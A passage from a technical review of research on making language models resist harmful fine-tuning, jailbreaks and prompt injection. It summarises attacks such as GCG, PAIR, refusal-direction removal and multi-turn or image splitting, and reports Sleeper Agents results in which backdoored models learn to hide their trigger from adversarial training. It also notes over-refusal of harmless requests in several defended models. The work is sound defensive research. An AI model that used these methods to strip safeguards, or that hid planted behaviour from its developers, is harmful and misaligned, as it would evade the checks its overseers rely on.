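On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the score for Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and the attack also improved the model's general ability, from 45.1% to 53.7% correct.

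The 72 increases vary widely, from 0.022 to 0.520. VAA on Zephyr-7B-β, another of the four models, never scored above 0.069 at any learning rate, so an attacker would have gained almost nothing from three passes through the harmful data. But the defense lowered the model's accuracy on the general questions from 66.4% to 42.5% even before any attack. After the attack at the highest learning rate, accuracy was down to 37.8%.

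The same defence behaved differently on Qwen3-8B. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell back to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, roughly what guessing would give. The attack made the model willing to comply, which is a partial success on the harmfulness score alone, but left it too damaged for an attacker who needs a competent assistant. The damage was smaller with CTRAP on Zephyr, where general ability fell from 57.4% to 50.1% and harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

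The experiment was limited to one random seed per run and a single harmful dataset. The researchers had also used the 600 questions to choose settings for some of the defences. The experiment covered only three passes, so even VAA on Zephyr might fail later.

### When the attacker sets the budget

The 72 runs do not test long simulated attacks. Of the six defences, only Booster and CTRAP include a simulated attack in the loss, and that attack is just one step long, so it is unsurprising that they give little protection against 3,375 real steps. TAR was not in the experiment. PATCHER's tests used more harmless data and stopped sooner. Nobody has tested PATCHER on the same three passes of purely harmful data, but its developers' warning about such data suggests that it would not do well.

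In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much training an attacker needs to overcome TAR. They fine-tuned ordinary and protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on hazardous biology text until they answered more than 60% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly. At one learning rate, the ordinary model took about 20 steps, several earlier unlearning methods took between 20 and 45, and TAR took about 66. The ordinary model started closer to the threshold, because it already answered 48% correctly. Still, TAR was among the slowest to reach it, which fits the idea that simulating longer attacks delays attackers.

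The 66 steps are also close to the 64 that TAR simulates, but this may be a coincidence. At half the learning rate, TAR lasted about 126 steps, and at a tenth, the attack had made little progress after 510. An attacker who tries several learning rates can use whichever breaks TAR fastest, so 66 is the relevant number.

Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit for a broad class of defences that work only by slowing training down. An attacker who knows how such a defence works can restore fast training by enlarging the model, though the resources this takes grow in proportion to the model's size. The result does not obviously cover defences that remove knowledge, because faster training does not supply the missing knowledge.

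If the attacker chooses the budget after release, the number of steps needed to reach a given level of harm is more informative than the success rate at 2,000 steps. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report resistance this way in *DETER*, for a defence that simulates no attacker. They trained models from scratch on text with most medical content filtered out, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text.

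They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model match one trained without filtering. The attacker used the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest. For a model with about a billion weights, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens against filtering alone and 2.09 million against the new method, about 20 times as many. For a model a ninth of the size, the new method required only three times as many tokens as filtering alone.

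Even at twenty times the size, the attacker's budget was small compared with the roughly 20 billion tokens the billion-weight model had trained on. Undoing the protection took about 0.01% of that amount. But resistance grew with model size without any added simulated adversaries, whereas increasing the number of attack vectors from 30 to 75 gave PATCHER almost no improvement.

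## Variety of jailbreak styles in refusal training

Simulated jailbreaks take so little computation that developers can train models on tens of thousands of them. Several research groups have compared training on one style with training on many. Their results disagree, possibly because some of the models had been exposed to many attacks before the experiments began.

### Refusals and harmless look-alikes

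In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. To prepare the model for jailbreaks, the developer also trains it to refuse disguised versions of these requests, such as ones framed as role-play or written in a cipher.

A model trained only on jailbreak prompts paired with refusals can lower its loss by refusing everything that looks like a jailbreak, including a novelist's request for a harmless story. This is called over-refusal. Developers try to prevent it by adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in form and pairing them with real answers.

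*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) introduced a public dataset of about 262,000 prompts with responses. It contains 50,050 plain harmful requests, 50,050 plain harmless requests that resemble them, 82,728 jailbreaks, and 78,706 harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

### Tactics from real conversations

The researchers collected jailbreak tactics from records of people's conversations with chatbots. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 jailbreak prompts, then used GPT-4 to search almost 17,000 prompts for these tactics and new ones. After merging near-duplicates, they had 5,688 tactics. The average prompt combined about six tactics. An older public safety dataset yielded only 66 tactics from 500 prompts.

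A language model created each new jailbreak by rewriting a plain harmful request with two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Two filters discarded rewrites that had drifted off topic or become harmless.

Even a dataset of this size contains only a small fraction of the possible combinations of tactics. The 5,688 tactics form about 16 million pairs, and a prompt with seven tactics contains 21 of them. The 82,728 jailbreaks could therefore include at most 11% of all pairs, even if every prompt used seven tactics and no pair occurred twice. KataGo's developer faced the same problem with cyclic positions in Go.

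The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with seven billion weights, on 300,000 ordinary examples plus different parts of the safety data. In the table, the first three columns of figures show attack success rates in per cent, and the last shows the percentage of harmless jailbreak look-alikes that the model refused.

| Safety data | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks from the same generator | Jailbreak templates written by people | Look-alikes refused |
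|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreak-style, harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 54.8 |
| Jailbreak-style, harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Plain and jailbreak-style, harmful only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

Training on plain requests gave little protection against jailbreaks. More surprisingly, the model trained only on jailbreak-style prompts still fulfilled a fifth of the plain harmful requests.

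Adding the harmless look-alikes to the jailbreaks prevented over-refusal and also cut the success rate of the human-written templates from 44.3% to 16.0%, even though these templates came from a different source. This fits the theory of invariant features, which predicts that harmless stories help by weakening the link between stories and harm. Part of the gain may come from the additional safety data.

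The amount of data also mattered. In separate runs with 150,000 ordinary examples, the first 2,000 safety examples brought a large improvement, but the researchers needed up to 60,000 to raise the average score for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones above 95%.

### One style or twelve

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) varied the number of jailbreak styles. Their dataset, Egida, contains 2,949 harmful requests on 27 topics. They rewrote each request in 18 styles from earlier work and in two more that a language model produced.

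The test set used nine styles and three of nine broad topic groups that were left out of training, so every test request was new in both style and subject. The nine styles are less varied than they may appear. Seven are variants of one published attack, and another comes from an attack that also supplied two of the training styles.

The researchers trained the models with direct preference optimization. For each prompt that had drawn an unsafe answer, they supplied a safe answer and trained the model to make it more likely relative to the unsafe one. Across four models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, this cut the attack success rate by 10 to 30 percentage points. In three of the four models, most of the reduction came from the first 2,000 examples.

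Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 jailbreak styles, and on 1, 2, 4 or 6 topic groups. Greater variety sometimes lowered the attack success rate, but not significantly, and the number of examples had a stronger effect. They conclude that variety helps but "is not fundamental".

The curve may be this flat because all four models had already received safety training from their makers, which could have included many jailbreaks. If so, even the one-style models had been trained on more than one style. The experiment therefore measures what extra styles add to a model that already has some resistance. Small differences would also be hard to detect, because the language model that graded the answers agreed with human raters only 78% of the time, about as often as the human raters agreed with one another.

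More examples also led to over-refusal in some models. The larger Llama model became the safest of the four, but with nearly 4,000 examples it refused over 20% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. With 50,000 examples, partly from other datasets, the smaller Llama model refused up to 70% of the hardest of these requests. The larger Qwen model's refusal rate barely changed.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing in harmless data because every mixture they tried made the model less safe. This seems to conflict with the results of *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, but the two studies used different kinds of harmless data. Garcia-Gasulla's team used general requests, which probably taught the model little about telling a jailbreak from an innocent prompt in the same style.

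*AttentionSwitch* (2026) also found little benefit from more families. Its method selects a few of a model's attention heads, the components that let each word draw on other words, and strengthens or weakens their effect. The table gives the average percentage of attacks the model rejected.

| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected, % |
|---|---|
| Plain requests | 96.4 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 98.3 |
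| Jailbreaks optimized by a program | 97.2 |
| All three | 96.6 |

Training on plain requests was enough here, whereas Llama 2 remained vulnerable to jailbreaks after such training. One possible reason is that when training adjusts only a few attention heads, the model has few ways to resist one style and fail on another. The domain shattering dimension, in Dwork and colleagues' terms, would then be small, and few training domains would suffice. Different jailbreaks may also work through a shared mechanism inside the model. But these results are averages, which could hide a style that the model resists poorly.

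### Wording, purpose and disguise

In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) distinguish variety in jailbreaks' wording, harmful purpose and tactics. They had a language model play many invented characters, whose different backgrounds led to different requests. They then varied one of these three at a time, using an eight-billion-weight model that they describe as unaligned.

Safety training worked better when the wording of its examples varied. With 3,000 training examples in varied language, the average attack success rate over seven test sets was 12%, compared with 19% when the examples used simpler or more repetitive language and 27% without safety training. The range of harms covered also mattered. A model trained on only two of 14 categories of harm was somewhat safer in those two than a model trained on all 14, but less safe in the others.

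To vary the tactics, Wu and colleagues disguised the same requests in three ways. They put one set in the past tense, rewrote another with ReNeLLM (an attack that rewords, restructures and misspells requests), and used a mix of six methods for the third. The table gives attack success rates as percentages, and its last column averages five test sets.

| Training | Past-tense requests | Requests in an invented persona | Five other test sets |
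|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 44 | 34.6 |
| Past tense only | 12 | 49 | 21.2 |
| ReNeLLM only | 20 | 36 | 16.6 |
| Six methods | 3 | 9 | 11.6 |

Training on the past tense gave no protection against personas. The six-method mixture did much better against them, but it included persona prompts, so personas were not an unseen attack for that model. The last column is a fairer test of carry-over, and there training on six methods beat training on one by about five to ten percentage points.

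The mixture protected better against past-tense requests than training on those alone, even though they made up only part of its examples. This may be because its attacks were stronger. In the mixture, a disguised request replaced the original only if it had succeeded against the untrained model, and Wu and colleagues describe no such filter for the single-method sets. Some of the apparent benefit of variety could therefore come from more effective attacks. The starting model may also have seen fewer styles before the experiment than the Egida models had, which would leave it more to learn from additional styles.

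### Learning a new style from one example

A developer that hosts its own model can wait for a new style to appear and then respond quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Rapid Response* with six jailbreak strategies. The defender saw one successful prompt for each strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of that prompt with other harmful goals, a step the researchers call jailbreak proliferation.

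The most effective defence used these imitations to fine-tune a separate filter, which checked each prompt before it reached the chatbot. This reduced the success rate of new attacks with the same strategy by 99.6%, and that of unfamiliar variants, such as those using a different code to hide the request, by 93.6%. A defence based on matching text patterns also stopped most familiar attacks, but its effectiveness dropped more on the variants.

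Peng and colleagues also separated the effect of variety from that of volume. When they used fewer imitations, they repeated the examples to keep the training set the same size. The average attack success rate was 12% when they repeated only the original prompt and about 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations. Using a more capable imitator helped less. Going from the weakest to the strongest lowered the rate by roughly 40%, though the rate did not fall with every increase in capability.

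So variation within a family can be very useful, even when it all comes from one prompt. But each unseen variant belonged to a strategy the defender had observed, so the experiment doesn't measure resistance to a seventh strategy. The attackers also did not adapt to the new filter.

Peng and colleagues note that rapid response depends on noticing a jailbreak before it does serious damage. Their experiments assume that the developer can recognize harmful answers after sending them. If a single answer can cause a catastrophe, the developer learns from it too late. For an open-weight model, the developer still has to supply the variety of jailbreaks before release.

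### Larger models and attacks in new places

The number of examples needed also depends on the model's size. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained language models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion weights to classify texts, for example as spam or genuine email (*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, 2024). The main attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to find a short string that, when added to the end of a text, makes the model misclassify it.

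In each round of adversarial training, the researchers produced 200 new attacks on the current model and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Those five rounds produced only 1,000 different attacked texts, all from one attack family. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but they needed more computation overall because each round took more.

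Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

How far the resistance carried over depended on the new attack:

- Models of every size that had trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its string word by word without using gradients.
- Training on random strings helped small models somewhat against GCG, reducing its success rate from above 95% to below 75%, but helped large models less.
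- When GCG placed its string 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their resistance. Small models improved more slowly or stopped improving.
- When the string came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted it.

The last attack uses the same search method as the training attack and differs only in where the string goes. The two would probably be counted as one attack family, yet training on thousands of attacks with the string at the end of the text did not prepare the models for it. Howe and colleagues ran this test with only one random seed, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

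They also compared the computation that attackers and defenders need. For an attack success rate of 2%, the relationship is roughly

$$A\propto D^{\,s},\qquad s<1$$

where D is the computation spent on adversarial training and A is what the attacker then needs. If s were 0.5, doubling D would raise A by only 41%. The exponent was below one for every model size, and it was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one in training. For a given amount of adversarial training, larger models did require more computation to attack. Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. Most of their experiments used classifiers, however, and a chatbot can fail in many more ways than by choosing the wrong label.

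### The same request in another structure

An attacker can also change how a request reaches the model without changing its meaning. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs et al., 2025) compares pairs of attacks with the same content. One version might put everything in a single message and the other spread it over several turns, or one might use text and the other pictures of text. The paper calls a system safe for a link between two versions if a safe response to either guarantees a safe response to the other.

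None of the tested models met this standard. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful conversational attacks worked only when spread over several turns, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. Testing only single messages would have missed the first group. Splitting an attack over several pictures raised its average success rate across the models from 16.4% to 28.4%, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was more vulnerable to single pictures. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

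Broomfield and colleagues convert inputs to a structure that safety training already covers, instead of simulating every structure. The model first restates the input as a plain English instruction without answering it. If it refuses the restated version, the user receives that refusal. Otherwise the model answers the original.

A defense that has the model restate each input cut the attack success rate from 44% to 6% on the two types of picture attack that had worked best against GPT-4o. Refusals of harmless inputs rose only from 13% to 17%. With NeMo Guardrails, an existing filter, 7% of attacks succeeded, but the filter refused 42% of harmless inputs. The restating defense depends on the model finding the harmful meaning when it restates the input. It also runs outside the model's weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out.

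### Learning the marks of a simulation

Training may also teach a model to recognize the simulated attacks themselves. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to misbehave whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt, then tried to remove the behaviour with adversarial training. They used another language model to search for prompts that caused misbehaviour without the marker, and trained the original models to behave well on those prompts.

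After adversarial training, the model stopped misbehaving on the simulated adversaries' prompts but still misbehaved almost every time its real trigger appeared. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hides the problem from the developer. The simulated adversaries never produced the real trigger, so adding more of them would not necessarily have helped. Because the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training would produce anything similar.

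Ordinary defences can learn the marks of an attack without anyone planting them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied models that developers had fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. They describe the risk with the inequality

$$I(\phi(x);z)\gg I(\text{intent}(x);z)$$

Here x is a prompt, z is its label (attack or harmless), and φ(x) is a surface feature such as the position of an instruction. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If position predicts the label much better than intent does in the training data, a model can reach a low loss by learning position.

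Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. The original Llama 3 model refused the second question 4% of the time. After fine-tuning with StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, it refused the second question 90% of the time but the first only 6%. SecAlign, another defence, raised refusals of the second question to 34%. Such defences should guard against extra instructions in retrieved text, but both questions here were harmless.

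Similarly, inserting a single word common in attacks raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%, while inserting unrelated technical terms of similar length did not. On topics missing from the defence's training data, accuracy fell by up to 40%.

Li and colleagues measured how often the models wrongly refused harmless prompts, which does not prove that the same models miss unusual attacks. But Howe and colleagues' results suggest that models can miss them, since models trained against strings at the end of a text failed when the strings came at the start. In each study, the training attacks all appeared in the same position, so adding attacks in other positions, or harmless instructions at the end, would probably help more than adding more attacks of the same kind.

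### Results from a developer's own tests

Developers publish some of their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, reports the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The card for Claude Sonnet 5, from the same month, reports better resistance to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6 had. An outside benchmark is more independent than a developer's own test, but a good score does not show that the attacks differed from those in training.

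Resistance does not improve in every respect from one model to the next. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation, improved both results without further training.

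The success rate of injection attacks can vary greatly with the setting and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

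If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 98% after 20 attempts. The much slower rise suggests that Opus 4.6 was easy to attack in some situations and hard in others.

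## Generated and internal adversaries in place of a list of attacks

A jailbreak framed as fiction and one written in a rare language may share no words, but both succeed by changing the activations that would otherwise lead the model to refuse. If many attacks cause the same few internal changes, a developer could simulate an adversary inside the model by making those changes directly, without having to find a prompt or fine-tuning dataset that causes them.

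### Disturbing the activations

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into an early part f, which turns an input into activations, and a later part g, which turns the activations into an output. Ordinary adversarial training changes the input x. Latent adversarial training changes the activations f(x):

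$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The appeal of this objective follows from a short argument. Suppose an attack turns x into a(x) and thereby moves the activations by at most ε. Then

$$L\big(g(f(a(x))),\,y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The attack can do no more damage than the worst internal disturbance of the same size, however it rewrites the text. A network with a small loss on the right-hand side would resist all such attacks, including kinds nobody has thought of. But developers can only approximate the maximum, and they do not know how far a new attack will move the activations. Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose ε. Many disturbed states also cannot arise from any real input, so part of the training may go into resisting impossible attacks.

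An image classifier was tested on 18 attacks from a later version of Kang and colleagues' collection, none of which had been used in its training. Latent training improved a combined measure of accuracy on unaltered pictures and accuracy under attack 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Most versions of the network given ordinary adversarial training resisted the 18 attacks less well than before that training. Latent training had a much smaller advantage for a text classifier that looks for descriptions of injuries, where its improvement against adversarial texts written by people was only 1.1% greater.

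The method depends heavily on which layer the developer disturbs. Casper and colleagues chose layers by comparing accuracy with and without attacks. If they used the test attacks for this comparison, those attacks were not completely held out. Some settings of both methods made a language model respond more strongly to triggers the researchers had planted. Hubinger and colleagues found a similar effect with adversarial training.

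These experiments did not include jailbreaks. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version of the method, which aims the disturbance at a particular harmful behaviour instead of at any increase in the loss. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses this version to stop models from leaking private information. Each simulated attack changes the activations at four depths of the network in eight small steps. Training then makes the disturbed model less likely to leak, while other loss terms keep the undisturbed model safe and useful.

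### Removing the refusal direction

A more specific internal adversary removes one direction from the model's activations. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work on how chatbots refuse, which averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages, r, is the refusal feature, and changing it can switch refusals on or off.

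To remove the feature from an activation h, Yu and colleagues first scale r to length 1, giving r̂, and then compute

$$h'=h-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h+\bar r$$

where r̄ is the average component of harmless requests along r̂. For example, take r̂ = (1, 0), h = (3, 2) and r̄ = (0.5, 0). The result is (0.5, 2). Along the refusal direction, the harmful request now looks like an average harmless one, and everything else about it is unchanged.

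Yu and colleagues examined four kinds of jailbreak: strings optimized by GCG, prompts repeatedly rewritten by a second language model (PAIR), prompts produced by a genetic algorithm (AutoDAN), and human-written templates. All four moved the activations partly in the direction opposite to the refusal feature, r. When they reset this feature to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the successful jailbreaks stopped working.

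Their training method, ReFAT, removes the feature from harmful requests with probability p and trains the model to refuse anyway:

$$\min_\theta\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[p\log P(y\mid x,\,H-R)+(1-p)\log P(y\mid x,\,H)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log P(y\mid x,\,H)\big]$$

H stands for the activations in all layers, R for the refusal feature in each layer, and y for the desired answer. Training leaves out the r̄ term for speed. The refusal feature changes as the model learns, so the developer recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

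The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Llama-3-8B.

| Further training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Refusal feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
| Plain refusals | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
| GCG attacks | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 43.9 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 45.0 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |

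Both internal methods protected the model from GCG better than training on GCG attacks did. On Mistral-7B, which is easier to jailbreak, ReFAT reduced GCG's success rate from 63.5% to 16.6%, while training on GCG attacks reduced it to 22.7%. PAIR's success rate fell from 69.7% to 21.8% after ReFAT and to 39.5% after training on GCG attacks. Simulating GCG also takes about 1,700 times as many passes through the model as ReFAT.

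The last column shows that training against internal adversaries can also miss some attacks. The latent-trained model had learned to withstand disturbed activations, but removing a single direction still made it comply 45% of the time. Another research group trained that model, possibly on different data, so the comparison with ReFAT is not controlled.

None of the four jailbreaks appeared in ReFAT's training, but they were the same four in which Yu and colleagues had looked for a shared mechanism. A fifth kind, chosen afterwards, would be a stricter test. Yu and colleagues also found that some of the GCG strings that still worked led the model to answer in Italian or very informal English, far from the standard English requests used to define the refusal feature. They suggest computing the feature from more varied requests, so ReFAT still needs varied data even though it needs no list of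 attacks.

Their claim that removing the feature approximates the worst possible disturbance is less well supported than it sounds. They ranked the refusal direction against 99 random directions and found that, when taken from the last few layers, it was among the most damaging. But Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically only about 0.016. If a much more damaging direction exists, 99 random draws would almost certainly miss it.

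### A network that generates the attack

The same idea can replace simulated fine-tuning runs like TAR's. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, use a hypernetwork instead, which is a network that outputs weights for another network. It reads the model's activations on a harmful request and produces, in a single pass, the two small matrices, B and A, of a LoRA addition meant to make the model comply:

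$$(B,A)=G_\phi(X_\theta)$$

G is the hypernetwork, φ its weights and X_θ the activations in the layer under attack. For each request, let m be the log-probability of a safe answer minus that of a harmful one, measured with the addition in place. The hypernetwork learns to lower m, and the defender learns to raise it by minimizing

$$L_{\text{safe}}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

If m is 2, this loss is 0.13. If the hypernetwork finds an addition that lowers m to −1, the loss rises to 1.31, and the defender must change its weights to reduce it. Training alternates between the two, so the attack stays fitted to the current model. A separate loss, computed without the harmful addition, preserves the model's general abilities.

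The developer can calculate exactly how a change to the defended model would alter the hypernetwork's attack, and so avoids the first-order approximation that TAR and PATCHER use. But the calculation covers only attacks the hypernetwork generates, and real fine-tuning may produce different ones. The defender also faces only one learned opponent, so Vinitsky and colleagues' swap test would be worth repeating on AntiDote, with newly trained hypernetworks as the attackers.

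Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten defended models, with 0.6 to 27 billion weights, on data that were 20% harmful. Afterwards, models defended with AntiDote gave unsafe answers 7.4% of the time on average, compared with 38.6% for ordinary safety training, 29.0% for TAR and 9.6% for Booster. AntiDote resisted real fine-tuning even though it had trained only against generated additions. But Booster did nearly as well, and it had given a Llama model almost no protection in Zloczower and colleagues' tests with purely harmful data. So the attack on AntiDote was probably too mild to show whether it would resist a persistent attacker.

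Sanyal and colleagues also ran 52 attacks of many kinds, including jailbreak prompts and direct changes to activations and weights. AntiDote kept harmful answers low against most of them. Booster and TAR did slightly better than AntiDote against hypothetical framing and against prompts that bury the request among harmless instructions. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that these prompts make the activations look harmless, so a defence that relies on unusual activations has little to react to.

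### How much different jailbreaks have in common

Whether internal adversaries can replace a list of attacks depends on how much the attacks have in common. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) collected 26 types of jailbreak and, for each type that worked well, averaged the change it caused in the model's activations to get a jailbreak vector. In four models that are easy to jailbreak, the vectors of different types had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. Subtracting one type's vector while the model answered often stopped jailbreaks of other types, much more reliably than subtracting a random vector of the same length. Even the vector from GCG, whose strings are gibberish, worked against jailbreaks in readable English.

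Ball and colleagues then removed from each vector the part that makes a request seem less harmful, and the vectors remained almost as similar to one another as before. Jailbreaks therefore seem to share more than one component, and ReFAT's single direction may capture only part of what they share.

These experiments also have a less encouraging interpretation. If a model decides whether to refuse along one direction, any successful jailbreak must end with a low value along that direction, however it works. Pushing the activations back would then restore refusal, but this wouldn't show that the jailbreaks work in similar ways. ReFAT trains the model to depend less on that direction, and attackers may then succeed by other means. Recomputing the direction every four steps helps only if the new attacks still show up in the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

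Research on transfer between models offers indirect support. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and tried all 10,329 resulting prompts on 20 open-weight models. To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which 100 others each model represented as most similar to each prompt. The similarity score is

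$$m=\frac{|N_1\cap N_2|}{|N_1\cup N_2|}$$

where N₁ and N₂ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models. In pairs of models with a high score, the jailbreaks that worked best on one were reliably the ones that succeeded on the other. Some pairs with low scores showed this pattern too, but no very similar pair lacked it.

Angell and colleagues also tested whether similar representations cause jailbreaks to transfer between models. They trained one model to imitate a target model's answers to only harmless requests. This made the two models' representations more alike, and jailbreaks then transferred better between them.

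This shows that two models can share a weakness, but not that two attacks exploit the same weakness within one model. A later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, suggests that some attacks exploit different weaknesses. Jailbreaks that give the model a persona transferred between models far more often than those that hide the request in a cipher, which seem to rely on quirks of particular models. Ball and colleagues left out two common encodings of this kind, so their similarity figures may not apply to ciphers.

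*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against a shared mechanism. The researchers applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed before the model began to answer. When training included every method, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on each of five models, and over 80% on three of them. The researchers then left out one of the ten most successful methods at a time and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, compared with about 50% for guessing.

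A probe can fail this test even if the attacks share a feature. For example, if a new attack raised every prompt's score by the same amount, the scores would still rank the prompts correctly, but the probe's cut-off would be in the wrong place. Kirch and colleagues also say that universal features may exist in a form their probes could not detect.

Their other experiment suggests that such features may not be single directions. They used the probes to push activations away from compliance and measured how often the models fulfilled 100 plain harmful requests. On average, the models fulfilled 21.0% of the requests without intervention, 15.2% with a linear probe, which moves every activation in the same direction, and 4.8% with a small neural network, which can move each activation in a different direction.

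These results suggest that jailbreaks written in ordinary language share a substantial component but also have parts of their own, and that ciphers may share much less. A defence based on the shared component should reduce the success of many unseen attacks, as ReFAT does, but not stop all of them.

### Counting directions instead of attacks

With internal adversaries, a developer must decide how many directions or regions inside the model the simulated changes should cover, rather than how many attacks to simulate. If every jailbreak worked by lowering the same feature, one internal adversary could replace thousands of prompts. In Dwork and colleagues' terms, those attacks would form a single family, because a model that refuses without the feature would resist them all.

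One simple measure of coverage takes the change v that a real attack causes in the activations and projects it onto the space that the simulated changes span:

$$\text{coverage}(v)=\frac{\lVert P v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

P is the projection. With a single simulated direction, coverage is the square of its cosine with v, so two jailbreak vectors with a cosine of 0.49 cover 24% of each other, and two with a cosine of 0.66 cover 44%. Training against one jailbreak type's vector would therefore leave more than half of another type's change unsimulated, though the missing part may matter less for refusals. Random directions would close the gap very slowly, since 41 of them in 4,096 dimensions cover only 1% of a given change on average.

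*Steering Beyond the Support*, an ICML 2026 paper, searches for useful directions without any example jailbreaks. Its inner step starts from activations on harmful requests that the model refuses and moves them in varied directions to imitate a jailbroken model. Its outer step trains a steering mechanism that pushes these activations back towards refusal and leaves those for harmless requests alone. A forum post, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, illustrates how a search without examples can work. It describes training a vector to change later activations as much as possible when added in an early layer. Some of these vectors override a model's safety training.

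Across three language models and six well-known families of jailbreak, attack success rates with the steering defence were mostly below 5%. The researchers also measured how much of the space of real jailbreak activations their simulated ones covered, and this share grew during training. Other developers of internal adversaries could run the same check, but they would need real attacks for comparison. High coverage of six known families does not guarantee coverage of a seventh, so developers still need varied attacks for testing, even if they can train without them.

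Like Broomfield and colleagues' restating defence, the steering mechanism is separate from the model's weights, so it protects only models that a company hosts itself.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also try to make a model safer without simulating any adversary, by removing hazardous text from the training data before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest version dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed 8.4% of the main training data. A gentler version used a classifier to put some of the documents back in the last phase of training. The filtering did not reduce general abilities and took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

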